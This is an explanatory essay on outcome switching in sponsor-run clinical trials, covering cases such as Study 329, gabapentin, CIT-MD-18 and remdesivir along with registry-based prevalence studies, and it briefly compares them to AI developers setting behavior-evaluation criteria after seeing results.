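# Outcome switching in sponsor-run clinical trials as a precedent for AI behavior standards set after the results

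## What outcome switching is, and when changing an outcome is legitimate

Outcome switching is reporting different outcomes in a clinical trial from the ones the researchers specified in advance, without telling readers. An outcome is whatever researchers measure to judge a treatment, such as deaths within a year, a score on a depression scale, or days in hospital. A company that tests its own drug has a reason to prefer some outcomes to others once it has seen the results. AI developers are in a similar position because they grade their own products by criteria they write themselves.

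Researchers sometimes have good reasons to change an outcome midway through a trial, and disclose that they did. Such a change is not outcome switching. Telling the two apart requires knowing the order of steps in a trial.

### One trial from protocol to publication

Suppose a company is testing a new migraine drug. As the sponsor, it initiates the trial and is responsible for it. Its staff first write a protocol, the document that fixes the trial's design: 400 patients, half on the drug and half on a placebo, for twelve weeks. In the protocol they also name a primary outcome (or primary endpoint), the one measure by which they will judge the trial. They choose the change in migraine days per month between the start and week 12. They also list secondary outcomes, which add detail but don't determine whether the trial succeeded: average pain, use of painkillers, days off work, and the share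 of patients whose migraine days fall by half.

Before the first patient enrolls, the company enters the trial in a trial registry, a public database such as ClinicalTrials.gov. The entry is dated, and anyone can see later edits to it. Recording outcomes and analyses in a dated record before collecting data is called preregistration. The company's statisticians also write a statistical analysis plan, which specifies details such as which test to use, how to count patients who drop out, and how to handle a missing diary. They should finish it before unblinding, when the people running the trial learn which patients received the drug. Only a separate data monitoring committee may look at results by treatment group before then, so it can stop the trial if the drug proves harmful or plainly effective.

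Now the company unblinds the data. Migraine days fell by the same amount in both groups, but painkiller use at week 8 fell further on the drug. The p-value was 0.03, meaning that a useless drug would produce a gap at least that large in 3% of trials. The company can publish a negative trial with a secondary finding, or it can publish a paper, possibly with every number accurate, in which painkiller use at week 8 is the main result and migraine days hardly appear.

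### Why the order matters

Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one as extreme in fewer than 5% of trials. That 5% holds for a single outcome, chosen beforehand. With several outcomes to pick from, the odds change. A useless drug has a 95% chance of staying below the threshold on any one outcome, so it stays below on all of *k* independent outcomes with probability 0.95^k. The chance of at least one "positive" is therefore

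1 − 0.95^k

which comes to 23% for five outcomes and 40% for ten. Most trials test for a difference in either direction, so some of these flukes will favor the placebo. Counting only the flukes in the drug's favor, the figures are about 12% and 22%, still far above the 2.5% that a single outcome would give.

Outcomes in real trials are seldom independent. A patient with fewer migraine days will probably take fewer painkillers, so the two measures tend to succeed or fail together, and the second adds less to the chance of a false positive than the formula assumes. If the test statistics for every pair of outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, the 23% drops to about 18% and the 40% to about 29%. If the correlation is perfect, the outcomes are in effect one outcome and the figure is 5%.

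But *k* can be larger than the list in the protocol suggests. Evans (2007), in *When and How Can Endpoints Be Changed after Initiation of a Randomized Clinical Trial?*, gives the example of a 24-week trial whose protocol lists "CD4 count" (a count of immune cells) as an outcome. That could mean the count at week 24, the change since the start, whether the count doubled, or whether it rose by at least 50 cells. If the researchers don't specify which one they mean, that single entry counts as four outcomes.

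A reader who knew how many outcomes the researchers had tried could compensate by setting a stricter threshold, but readers usually don't know. *Some Economics of Clinical Trials* (Ottaviani, 2024) quotes the French mathematician Cournot's complaint from 1843 that "unsuccessful tests usually leave no traces."

### The forms of switching

In the migraine trial, the company could switch outcomes in any of these ways:

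- It drops an outcome. Days off work showed nothing, and the paper omits them.
- It adds one. A quality-of-life score appears that was not in the protocol.
- It demotes the primary outcome, so that migraine days become one secondary result among several.
- It promotes a secondary outcome, such as painkiller use, to primary.
- It redefines an outcome, either in timing (week 8 in place of week 12) or in scale (the share of patients whose migraine days fell by half, in place of the average fall).

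Redefinition is probably the easiest to miss, because the name of the outcome can stay the same.

### What makes a change legitimate

Evans's main consideration is whether the decision to change an outcome is independent of the data the trial has produced so far. He wants reviewers to ask where the new information came from, whether anyone had looked at interim data, and who made the decision. A change is legitimate, then, when the people making it do not know the results by treatment group, state their reason, make the change on a date others can verify, and disclose it when they publish.

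The first condition is harder to meet than it looks. Evans points out that even pooled figures, with the two groups mixed together, can reveal how patients on the drug did. For example, if nearly all patients in a trial respond, then nearly all patients on the drug must have responded. Doctors also form impressions from watching their own patients, especially in a trial without blinding. He therefore doubts that sponsors, investigators or monitoring committees are always the right people to decide, and suggests an outside committee that has seen no data from the trial.

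Two cases in *The use of interim data and Data Monitoring Committee recommendations*, a review of trial reports, show the difference. In CAPRICORN, a trial of the heart drug carvedilol after heart attacks, the original primary outcome was death from any cause. The monitoring committee noticed that fewer patients were dying than predicted, too few for the trial to give a clear answer at its planned size. The steering committee then added a second primary outcome, death or hospital admission for heart trouble, and split the 5% significance threshold, giving 4.5% to the new outcome and 0.5% to the old. This kept the total risk of a false positive at or below 5%. The investigators explained the change in their paper, and the current reporting guideline for trials reprints such an explanation as a model, noting that the analysis was masked (*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*).

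The other case is a leukemia trial that compared fludarabine with chlorambucil. After the fact, its investigators changed the primary outcome from complete remission to survival without disease progression. Their stated reason concerned the response rate in the chlorambucil group, which nobody can know without seeing results by treatment. The change therefore fails the first condition, even though they disclosed it.

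If a trial's protocol is private, outsiders can't check whether its rules for changing an outcome were written before the results. ISCHEMIA was a seven-year heart disease trial. In January 2018, eleven months before its expected completion, its investigators widened the primary outcome in the registry from two kinds of event to five. Their 2012 protocol allowed an independent panel to change the outcome if too few events occurred across the two groups combined. But *Downstream Change of the Primary Endpoint in the ISCHEMIA Trial*, a critique, notes that the full protocol appeared on ClinicalTrials.gov only in February 2018. Outsiders could not have known about the rule until a month after the investigators used it.

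Evans allows one kind of change that draws on the trial's own data. In a very large trial, investigators can use the first stage to find a promising outcome and then test it only on data they collect afterward, so that the results that suggested the hypothesis aren't also used to confirm it.

A strict rule against changing outcomes will sometimes discard a true finding along with the flukes. The primary outcome of the Physicians' Health Study, a trial of aspirin, was total mortality. The interim data gave little hope of a benefit on mortality, but they did contain evidence that aspirin prevented heart attacks. Evans reports that the US Food and Drug Administration did not approve aspirin for that use because heart attacks were not the prespecified primary outcome.

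### The remdesivir trial

In February 2020 the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) began ACTT-1, a trial of the antiviral remdesivir in adults in hospital with Covid-19. The drug's maker, Gilead Sciences, supplied it, and Gilead employees took part in discussions of the protocol and in weekly calls. NIAID, rather than Gilead, was the sponsor and had the final decision on design. The trial is a useful example because the team publicly changed the primary outcome while it was running, and the trial report has enough detail to check the change against the four conditions.

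The original primary outcome was the patient's condition on day 15, on a scale from "at home with no limitations" to "dead." The new one was time to recovery, over four weeks. The dates below come from the preliminary report by Beigel and the study group in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (2020), the registry history in the systematic review *Efficacy and harms of remdesivir for the treatment of COVID-19*, and Dennis Bier and Arne Astrup's opinion piece in The BMJ, *Remdesivir in the plague year* (2020).

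| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 February | NIAID registers the primary outcome: a seven-point scale at day 15 |
| 21 February | Enrollment begins |
| 20 March | The registered scale goes from seven points to eight |
| 22 March | Trial statisticians propose time to recovery, with 72 patients enrolled |
| 2 April | The team finalizes the change in the protocol |
| 16 April | The new outcome appears in the registry |
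| 19 April | Enrollment ends |
| 27 April | The monitoring board reviews the results |
| 29 April | NIAID and Gilead announce the results |
| 22 May | The journal publishes the preliminary report |

According to Beigel, the statisticians who proposed the change did not know which patients were on remdesivir or have any knowledge of outcome data. No interim data existed when the team finalized the change. The reason for it came from outside the trial. Doctors were learning that Covid-19 could last longer than anyone had assumed in February, so a single check on day 15 might miss a difference that showed up later. Beigel discloses the change and the reason, but starts from the eight-point scale and leaves out the earlier seven-point version.

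The team kept the original outcome as the key secondary outcome, so readers can still see its result. In the preliminary report, patients on remdesivir recovered in a median of 11 days, against 15 on placebo. On the original day-15 measure, the odds of a better condition were 1.50 times as high with remdesivir (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.91). The final report, *Remdesivir for the Treatment of Covid-19* by Beigel, Tomashek and colleagues, gives a median recovery time of 10 days against 15 and nearly the same day-15 odds ratio, 1.5 (1.2 to 1.9). The trial would have succeeded on either outcome, so the change did not turn a failed trial into a successful one. This does not prove that the statisticians were blind to the data, and outsiders must rely mainly on the team's own account for that.

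*Group‐Sequential Designs With an Externally‐Driven Change of Primary Endpoint* (Yarahmadi, Dodd and colleagues, 2025) shows that even a change with purely outside causes can produce too many false positives if a committee has already been checking the old outcome and could have stopped the trial on it. (Dodd, of NIAID, also worked on ACTT-1.) The old outcome is most likely to stop a trial when chance has made its results look better, and if the new outcome correlates with the old, chance will have improved the results for both. Correcting for this requires a stricter threshold. In a simulated trial based on the remdesivir case, with a correlation of about 0.7, the test statistic for the new outcome had to reach 2.09, compared with 1.96 for a single conventional test. ACTT-1 had no earlier look to correct for, because its monitoring board first reviewed results 25 days after the team had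 finalized the change.

Disclosure was the weak point. The registry was updated two weeks after the protocol, and Bier and Astrup complained that neither announcement of 29 April mentioned the change. To people who checked the registry, the researchers seemed to have changed the outcome just before announcing a positive result. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Fauci's announcement of remdesivir trial findings leaves out crucial detail* quotes one critic who placed the change "just within the past two weeks." That was when the registry was updated, but the decision was made earlier, and a prompt update would have prevented the confusion. Even the registry update came before the monitoring board's review.

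Bier and Astrup also found it suspiciously lucky that, out of 24 secondary outcomes, the team had promoted the only one that looked promising in a Chinese trial of the same drug. That trial had 237 patients and found no significant benefit; the median time to improvement was 21 days on remdesivir and 23 without it. I̶t̶

 is possible that someone at ACTT-1 had heard of those results early. But Evans counts findings from another trial as an outside source, and for a sound reason: they may hint at what the drug does, but they cannot reveal which outcomes chance will favor in a different set of patients.

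Their other objection was that recovery matters less than death or serious complications. The new outcome does lose some information, because it counts both a patient who died and a patient still in hospital on day 29 as not recovered, whereas death was the worst category on the original scale. In the final report, 11.4% of remdesivir patients had died by day 29, against 15.2% on placebo, a difference that could be due to chance. The objection gained some weight later, when two drugs in ACTIV-1, another Covid-19 trial, reduced deaths but failed to show a benefit on time to recovery, according to *The statistical design and analysis of pandemic platform trials*. Even if the ACTT-1 team fixed its outcome before it knew the results, as it seems to have done, it could still have chosen the wrong one.

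The questions of timing and quality also apply to an AI developer that writes a behavior specification (an account of how its model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude) and then runs propensity evaluations, which test what the model tends to do rather than what it can do. If the developer chooses, reinterprets or revises a criterion after seeing the behavior it grades, the criterion is a post hoc standard. It may be a sensible standard, but a pass is weaker evidence than it would have been if the developer had settled the criterion first.

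## What internal company documents show

Readers need a trial's protocol to tell whether a journal article reports the outcomes the researchers planned, but drug companies have usually kept their protocols confidential. When patients, insurers or the US government sue a drug maker, it has to hand over its files, and parts of those files, including some protocols, later become public. Researchers can then compare what the company planned, what it found, and what it told doctors.

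### Gabapentin

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first approved gabapentin, sold as Neurontin, in 1993 as an epilepsy drug. Its makers, Parke-Davis and later Pfizer, also tested it for four uses the FDA had not approved: preventing migraine, and treating bipolar disorder, nerve pain and pain from tissue damage. Doctors may prescribe a drug for such "off-label" uses, but companies generally may not market it for them. However, FDA guidance has let companies distribute peer-reviewed articles about off-label uses if the articles are not false or misleading. A favorable article could therefore raise sales without an approval.

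In November 2009 Swaroop Vedula and colleagues published a comparison in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They had internal documents for 20 gabapentin trials, 12 of which had led to a publication. For each of the 12 they looked up the primary outcome in the protocol and checked it against the published report. The Pharma Letter's *Pfizer disputes NEJM findings of skewing data on Neurontin* (2009) gives the counts. In 8 of the 12 trials the two did not match. Six publications introduced a new primary outcome, five left out at least one that the protocol had named, two demoted a primary outcome to secondary, and two did not distinguish primary from secondary outcomes at all. (Some publications did more than one of these.)

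The protocols of the 12 trials listed 21 primary outcomes. The publications omitted six of these and reported four as secondary outcomes, leaving 11 as primary. They also reported 17 other primary outcomes, for a total of 28. Twelve of the 17 were new, and the other five were presumably secondary outcomes in the protocols.

The changes were related to the results. When the internal documents showed no significant effect on the original primary outcome, the company either did not report the trial in full or reported it with a different primary outcome. Eight publications claimed a significant benefit for gabapentin, but five of them had changed the primary outcome, so at most three showed a significant benefit on the original one. By subtraction, three of the other four publications apparently changed their primary outcome too, so a change did not always lead to a claim of significant benefit.

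These counts don't show why the changes were made. Company correspondence offers more evidence, and Vedula, Goldman and colleagues (2012) reviewed more than 20,000 pages of it for *Implementation of a publication strategy in the context of reporting biases*. Before the trials began, the company commissioned or wrote a "marketing assessment" for each off-label use. Each assessment compared the profits from seeking FDA approval with those from running trials and spreading the results through medical journals. The migraine assessment, dated 31 July 1996, recommended the journal route because approval would have come too close to the end of the patent. Before there were any results, it advised publishing them "if positive."

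Vedula and colleagues also found what they call spin in the publications from 8 of the 12 trials. Some of it was outcome switching or close to it. One article emphasized outcomes that were not in its protocol, and another emphasized significant secondary outcomes although the primary outcome had failed. Other examples involved delays or favorable framing. An internal report from February 2000 recorded negative findings from nerve pain trial 945-224, but the manuscript was not submitted to a journal until March 2002. The data were published in January 2003 in a pooled analysis of five company trials, which claimed an overall benefit.

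Pfizer rejected the 2009 study, saying that it "was derived from a report created for litigation" and had a plaintiffs' expert witness as co-author. It also alleged bias, insufficient data and poor methods. Pfizer is right about the litigation, since the senior author, Kay Dickersin, received the documents to write an expert report for lawyers suing the company. That is a good reason to check the study's counts. They can be checked because whether a protocol names an outcome as primary is a factual question, and Pfizer waived confidentiality over the documents she used. For the four uses studied, the researchers included every company-sponsored trial that the lawsuit brought to light and for which they had documents, so they did not pick out the worst ones. The complaint about insufficient data is stronger, because 12 publications about one drug are a small base for any wider claim.

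### Study 329

Study 329 is the best-known case, and its documents are detailed enough to trace individual outcomes from the protocol to the journal article. SmithKline Beecham, now part of GSK, sponsored the trial to test its antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil or Seroxat) in adolescents with major depression. The trial enrolled 275 patients aged 12 to 18 at 12 centers between 1994 and 1997. Each took paroxetine, the older antidepressant imipramine, or a placebo for eight weeks.

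The protocol named two primary outcomes, both based on the Hamilton depression scale (HAM-D), on which higher scores mean worse depression. One was the average change in score, and the other was the share of "responders," patients whose score fell by at least half or ended at 8 or below. It also listed six secondary outcomes. Jureidini, McHenry and Mansfield (2008), in *Clinical trials and drug promotion*, compared these eight outcomes with the eight in the main results table of the 2001 article, whose first author was the psychiatrist Martin Keller. The p-values compare paroxetine with placebo. K-SADS-L is a structured psychiatric interview, and CGI is a clinician's overall rating of improvement.

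| Outcome | In the protocol | In the 2001 results table | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in HAM-D score | Primary | Yes | 0.13 |
| Responders | Primary | Yes | 0.11 |
| K-SADS-L depression scale | Secondary | Yes | 0.07 |
| Mean CGI score | Secondary | Yes | 0.09 |
| Autonomous function checklist | Secondary | No | 0.15 |
| Self-perception profile | Secondary | No | 0.54 |
| Sickness impact scale | Secondary | No | 0.46 |
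| Relapse in the follow-on phase | Secondary | No | 0.24 |
| HAM-D score of 8 or below | No | Yes | 0.02 |
| HAM-D depressed mood item | No | Yes | 0.001 |
| K-SADS-L depressed mood item | No | Yes | 0.05 |
| CGI score of 1 or 2 | No | Yes | 0.02 |

None of the eight outcomes in the protocol was significant. The article dropped four of them and added four others, all of which it reported as positive. It concluded that paroxetine was "generally well tolerated and effective for major depression in adolescents."

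The company's internal report says the four new outcomes came from an analysis plan written before the October 1997 unblinding. Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015), who reanalysed the trial in *Restoring Study 329* in The BMJ, repeatedly asked GSK for this plan and never received it. Keller, Birmaher and colleagues (2016) replied that they had added the measures before unblinding because specialists had come to doubt that the Hamilton scale worked well in young patients.

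The dated documents give this defense some support. Draft minutes of a teleconference in April 1997, six months before unblinding, mention both a HAM-D score of 8 or below and a CGI score of 1 or 2, but they describe the CGI measure only as a possible outcome. The HAM-D mood item does not appear in the record before unblinding, and the K-SADS-L item first appears at least eight months after unblinding. James McCafferty, a senior scientist at the company, later testified that the analysis had shown a strong statistical trend and that "we were looking for corroborative evidence."

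Even a complete and properly dated plan would not have supported the article's conclusion, because both primary outcomes had failed and new secondary outcomes don't change that. In the first draft, the authors called all eight reported outcomes "primary." In later drafts, they called them "depression-related" and argued that paroxetine worked because four of the eight were positive. A reviewer at *JAMA*, which rejected the paper in 1999, noticed that its definitions of "remission" (a score of 8 or below) and "response" overlapped. The authors then dropped the word "remission" but kept the remission result, placing it where a reader would expect the responder figures. The published text says that paroxetine beat placebo on response, "i.e. primary outcome measure." The results table a few lines away gives the correct p-value for responders, 0.11.

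Le Noury and colleagues reanalyzed the patient data using the protocol and found no significant benefit on any prespecified outcome. HAM-D scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine, 9.0 on imipramine and 9.1 on placebo (p = 0.20). This p-value is higher than the 0.13 in the table because it comes from a test comparing all three groups at once. The protocol required that test first and allowed comparisons between pairs of groups only if it was significant, but the company had skipped it. The reanalysis found no discrepancies with the efficacy numbers in the company's own report. The two sides disagreed about whether the drug worked because they used different outcomes and tests.

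For side effects, the numbers themselves differed. The 2001 article reported suicidal or self-injuring behavior in 5 of the 93 patients on paroxetine and 1 of the 87 on placebo, mostly under the label "emotional lability." Le Noury and colleagues counted 11 on paroxetine and 2 on placebo. They also had to make a choice after the fact, because the protocol did not specify a coding system for side effects. They chose the one the FDA uses now, coded the events without knowing which drug each patient had taken, and disclosed that other coders might classify some cases differently. GSK's own analysis of its pediatric paroxetine trials supports the direction of their finding. *Duty to Warn* (Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry, 2020) reports that in that analysis, 3.4% of patients on the drug had suicide-related events, against 0.9% on placebo.

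### Four positive results out of 27

Jureidini and colleagues say that Study 329 was positive on 4 of 27 known outcomes, or 15%. They counted the 8 outcomes in the protocol and at least 19 others that the company tested, so 27 is a minimum. Le Noury and colleagues, including Jureidini, later counted 28 variables with statistical comparisons in the company's report. Counting four outcomes as positive slightly favors the drug, because one of them has a p-value of exactly 0.05.

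The probability that chance alone produced four positive results depends on how strongly the 27 outcomes were correlated. If paroxetine did nothing and the outcomes were independent, an average trial would have 0.7 significant results in the drug's favor, and only about 0.4% of trials would have four or more, so four would suggest a real effect. But the outcomes were not independent. All four positive results measure depression in the same patients, two of them on the same scale. If every pair of the 27 had a correlation of 0.5, about 6% of trials of an ineffective drug would have four or more.

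The count doesn't prove that the four results were due to chance. Five of the prespecified outcomes also favored paroxetine, with p-values between 0.07 and 0.15, which could reflect either a small real benefit or chance. If there was a benefit, it was probably too small to matter much, since paroxetine beat placebo by 1.6 points on the Hamilton scale and the protocol had set 4 points as a clinically meaningful difference. The stronger criticism is that readers saw four successes in eight outcomes in the results table, when the company had tested at least 27.

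### The article since 2015

The article is still in print. In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle civil and criminal charges, including an allegation that it had helped prepare and distribute a misleading article about the trial. GSK later told the reanalysis team that it did not consider the article false, fraudulent or misleading, and that the article reflected the authors' honest views.

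On 8 September 2025 George Murgatroyd, a lawyer who had represented families of children who died by suicide after taking Paxil, sued the journal's owner and its publisher, Elsevier, to force a retraction. Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* reports that on 30 September the journal attached an expression of concern to the article, its first formal warning in 24 years. In the notice, the journal says that people have raised concerns and that a review is under way, but not what the concerns are.

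A judge dismissed the suit on 24 March 2026. According to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’*, he ruled that Murgatroyd lacked standing because he had not shown that a journal article is a consumer good under the District of Columbia's consumer protection law. The judge did not base the ruling on the article's accuracy, and he left Murgatroyd free to file again. Demasi's *Elsevier sued over continued sale of discredited Study 329* describes the narrower suit Murgatroyd has since filed, which would require Elsevier to show buyers a corrective notice before they pay for the article. The journal had not announced the result of its review when the first suit ended.

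### CIT-MD-18, a breach of the analysis plan

Another antidepressant trial shows that a company can change a trial's conclusion without changing its primary outcome. Forest Laboratories ran the trial, CIT-MD-18, between 1999 and 2002 to test citalopram in depressed patients aged 7 to 17. The protocol and the 2004 article had the same primary outcome, the change in score on a children's depression scale after eight weeks.

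Because of a packaging error, nine patients in Forest's CIT-MD-18 trial received tablets that revealed which treatment they were on. The protocol required any patient whose blind was broken to leave the study, with no further measurements of efficacy. Jureidini, Amsterdam and McHenry (2016), in *The citalopram CIT-MD-18 pediatric depression trial*, found that Forest calculated a p-value of 0.038 with eight of the nine patients included and 0.052 without them. Forest used the first figure as its main result, and the published article on the trial did not mention the packaging error.

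This breached the analysis plan but should not be counted as outcome switching, because the planned and published primary outcomes matched. Forest had already decided against keeping every randomized patient in the analysis in this situation, and it departed from that decision in the direction that made the trial a success. One could argue that its version was better, since statisticians often recommend keeping every randomized patient. The difference between 0.038 and 0.052 is also very small as evidence about the drug.

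The trial did involve switching among its secondary outcomes. The article omitted two with poor results and reported a "response" rate that was not in the protocol. A Forest email of April 2002 recommended submitting the paper as a brief report because in that format "we can avoid mentioning the lack of statistically significant positive effects" on secondary outcomes. In 2009 the FDA relied on CIT-MD-18 and one escitalopram trial to approve escitalopram, a closely related drug, for adolescents.

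### What litigation documents can prove

Internal documents are the best available evidence on timing and motive. A registry can show that an outcome changed, but not that staff were looking for support for a trend they had already seen, or that they chose an article format to leave results out. Documents can also support the sponsor's defense, as the April 1997 minutes do for two of the four new outcomes in Study 329.

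GSK's failure to produce the analysis plan makes it less likely that the plan existed, but companies sometimes lose documents. The published evidence in each case is also a selection from a larger set of documents. Forest produced over 63,000 documents, and one researcher searched them and passed about 750 to his co-authors. For Study 329, a law firm suing GSK gave Jureidini about 10,000 pages, of which only some became public. He and McHenry state that none of the withheld pages contradicts their account. To guard against error, they had Mansfield, who had not seen the confidential pages, check the draft against the public ones.

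The three main analyses of the two antidepressant trials are not independent of each other either. Jureidini is an author of all three, and the same law firm paid him for expert work in both lawsuits. Le Noury and colleagues disclose that David Healy, his co-author on the reanalysis, has testified for plaintiffs in paroxetine cases. *Those who control evidence* (2020) provides some outside confirmation. Its author, who has no involvement in legal actions against drug companies, read many of the same documents and found the interpretations accurate and reasonable.

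These cases can't show how common outcome switching is, because people sue when they already suspect wrongdoing and when enough money is at stake to pay for years of litigation. All three drugs had large off-label markets, and plaintiffs alleged deceptive promotion of each. The rate of eight mismatches in 12 published gabapentin trials therefore can't be applied to the whole industry. Estimating prevalence requires trials that researchers have sampled without regard to suspicion.

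## How often registered and published outcomes differ

Researchers estimate how common outcome switching is by taking a whole set of trials, such as all those that one ethics committee approved in a given year, and comparing the primary outcome each trial specified in advance with the one in its published report. The discrepancy rate is the share of trials in which the two differ. It depends a good deal on which document the researchers treat as the plan and how small a difference they count.

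### Protocols from Danish ethics committees

For *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials* (2004), Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues had unrestricted access to the protocols that investigators sent to the ethics committees for Copenhagen and Frederiksberg in 1994 and 1995. Investigators had never begun, finished or published 172 of the 274 randomized trials, which left 102 to compare with journal articles. The median trial had 27 outcomes, so the large number in Study 329 was not unusual.

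In 20 of the 102 trials, neither the protocol nor the article defined a primary outcome. Of the other 82, 51 (62%) had a major discrepancy between the protocol and the article. In 26 trials the article reported a primary outcome as non-primary, and in 20 it left one out. In 12 trials the article changed a non-primary outcome to primary, and in 11 it introduced a primary outcome that the protocol did not mention. Some trials had more than one of these discrepancies. None of the articles mentioned a change.

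Chan and colleagues also asked the investigators whether they had left any outcomes unreported. Of the 49 who replied, 42 wrongly said no, so asking investigators is a poor substitute for reading the protocol. But some of the discrepancies may come from badly written protocols. In 4 of the 10 trials where an unlabeled outcome became primary, the protocol had not named any primary outcome.

### Registries and their edit histories

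Later studies mostly compared papers with registry entries instead of protocols. Major medical journals have required registration for publication since 2005. In 2009 Mathieu and colleagues reported in *JAMA* on 323 trials in cardiology, rheumatology and gastroenterology. According to a summary by NEJM, the trials appeared in 2008 in 40 often-cited journals. Investigators had registered a clear primary outcome before the trial ended in only 147 of them, and in 46 of those (31%) the published primary outcome differed from the registered one. The 31% covers only these better-documented trials, because investigators had not registered 89 of the others and had registered the remaining 87 too late or too vaguely to allow a comparison.

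Jones, Keil and colleagues (2015), in *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials*, reviewed 27 such studies, including Mathieu's. The median discrepancy rate was again 31%, but the rates ranged from 0% (none of 66 trials) to 100% (in a study with one eligible trial). Half of the studies had rates between 17% and 45%.

Part of this spread arises because investigators can edit registry entries. If they change an entry to match their paper, a researcher who reads only the latest version finds no discrepancy. The median rate was 26% in the eighteen studies that used the latest version and 41% in the six that used the outcome as it stood before the trial enrolled patients. Jones and colleagues consider 41% the more informative estimate, but it is based on only six studies, one of which is the study with a single trial.

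Holst, Haslberger and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials*, used past versions of registry entries to track changes to the primary outcomes of 1,746 randomized trials. The trials all involved German university medical centers and ended between 2009 and 2017. For a random sample of 292, they also read the publications. The published primary outcome differed from the latest registry entry in 120 of these trials (41%). In another 41 (14%), the two matched, but the registry entry had changed since the trial began. Altogether, 161 of the 292 trials (55%) had some change to the primary outcome.

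That 55% includes small edits. Holst and colleagues counted a trial as changed if "seizure rate" became "seizure rate as recorded by family members," which makes the outcome clearer and may be harmless. Major changes, in which a primary outcome appeared, disappeared, or swapped places with a secondary one, affected 67 trials (23%). The reviewers also found the comparison with publications difficult. Their agreement before discussion was 0.46, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.81 when they compared one registry version with another.

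Only 2 of the 161 publications disclosed a change. One said that some of the primary outcomes would appear in a separate paper, and the other called its new outcome a "more sensitive and direct measurement."

Studies of particular fields give a wide range of rates:

- **Covid-19 drugs.** Kapp, Esmail and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials*, compared reports with the last registry entry before the trial started. They found inconsistent primary outcomes in 104 trials (49%), of which 16 disclosed the change.
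- **Colorectal cancer.** Pellat, Boutron and Ravaud (2022), in *Assessment of transparency and selective reporting of interventional trials studying colorectal cancer*, found switching in 23 of 101 trials. None disclosed it.
- **Malaria.** In *Dissemination and outcome reporting bias in clinical malaria intervention trials*, the primary outcomes in 124 of 466 publications did not match the registry at all, and those in another 98 matched only partly. Four publications gave specific reasons.
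- **Acupuncture.** Su, Han and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical evidence for outcome reporting bias in randomized clinical trials of acupuncture*, found different primary outcomes in 32 of 71 trials (45%).

Strictly, these rates are too high because they include disclosed changes. But outside the Covid-19 trials, disclosure is so rare that excluding those changes would barely lower the rates.

### Whether the results drove the changes

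Most of these comparisons show that an outcome changed, but not that the people who changed it had seen the data.

One indirect test is the direction of the change. A change favors significance if it adds a significant primary outcome, or drops or demotes one that was not significant. Mathieu and colleagues could judge the direction in 23 of their 46 trials, and in 19 of those the change favored significance. The pattern was weaker in other reviews. In the eight studies that Jones and colleagues could compare, a median of 50% of changes favored significance, which they think is an underestimate because the direction was often impossible to determine. In Pellat and colleagues' review, the figure was 6 out of 16.

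In the Danish trials, discrepancies favored significant results in 16 trials and nonsignificant results in 14. The direction was mixed in 11 trials and unclear in 10. Chan and colleagues suggest that investigators might switch toward a nonsignificant outcome because the significant result they dropped favored the control treatment, or because they wanted a nonsignificant result, for instance when the outcome was a side effect. These explanations are plausible, but a simpler one is too: many of the changes had nothing to do with the results.

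There is better evidence that results influence which outcomes investigators report in full. Across all efficacy outcomes in the Danish trials, the odds of full reporting were 2.4 times as high for significant outcomes as for nonsignificant ones. In a typical case, investigators would fully report 71% of significant outcomes and 50% of the others. When Chan and colleagues asked why efficacy outcomes were missing, investigators in 7 of 23 trials cited a lack of statistical significance. *Identifying outcome reporting bias in randomised trials on PubMed*, a later survey of authors, also lists this among the most common reasons. Investigators can give that reason only if they have seen the result, but it explains only why outcomes were left out, which is one form of switching.

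#### Larger reported effects

*Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome and Reported Intervention Effect* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) examined a random sample of trials published from 2011 to 2015. Of 389 trials with a clear primary outcome registered before the trial ended, 130 (33%) had changed it. About half of these (66) had omitted the registered outcome or no longer labeled it as primary, and 40 had introduced a new one.

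For the 338 trials with usable numbers, Chen and colleagues expressed each result as an odds ratio, arranged so that a value below 1 favors the treatment being tested. Odds ratios in trials with a changed outcome were on average 0.84 times those in the other trials (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.96), which they describe as a 16% larger effect. So if a trial that kept its outcome reported an odds ratio of 0.80, a similar trial with a changed outcome would report about 0.67.

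The finding is less secure than that figure suggests. Leaving out the 74 trials that compared more than two groups of patients raised the ratio to 0.96 (0.83 to 1.11), which is close to no difference. The analysis also compared different trials with each other, rather than the original and new outcomes of the same trial, and trials that change their outcomes may differ in other ways that make their effects look larger. Adjusting for funding, design and risk of bias did not weaken the result (the ratio became 0.81), but it can't rule out unmeasured differences.

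#### What registry dates add

Researchers can compare the dates of registry edits with the dates of the trial. Ramagopalan, Skingsley and colleagues (2014) did this for 89,204 trials in *Prevalence of primary outcome changes in clinical trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* and found that the primary outcome had changed in 32% of them. Some trials listed a primary completion date, which is when the last patient provides data for the primary outcome. In 30% of those trials, the primary outcome was changed after that date.

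Many of these changes were probably administrative. ClinicalTrials.gov had no field for the primary outcome until late 2004, and the field was optional until December 2012, so some investigators may only have been filling in a blank. Ramagopalan and colleagues therefore read the entries for two diseases they knew well and counted only clear differences, such as a switch from disability scores to relapse rate. They found such a change after the primary completion date in 32 of 187 multiple sclerosis trials (17%) and 158 of 1,475 diabetes trials (11%).

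Holst and colleagues divided the changes more finely, by when they were made. Of their 1,746 trials, the registered primary outcome was changed in 167 between the start and completion of the trial, in 159 between completion and publication, and in 131 after publication. People who edit an entry after publication know the results, but they may only be making the entry match the paper. Edits between completion and publication are more suspicious, because that is when investigators usually see the results. Holst and colleagues did not know when each trial's data were locked, so they could not tell which edits were made before anyone had seen the results.

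A registry edit can also come later than the decision it records, as it did in the remdesivir trial. If an outcome first appeared in the registry after the trial was completed, the investigators may therefore have chosen it from the results or may just have been slow to update the entry. But if it was registered before the first patient enrolled and never changed, nobody can have chosen it from the results.

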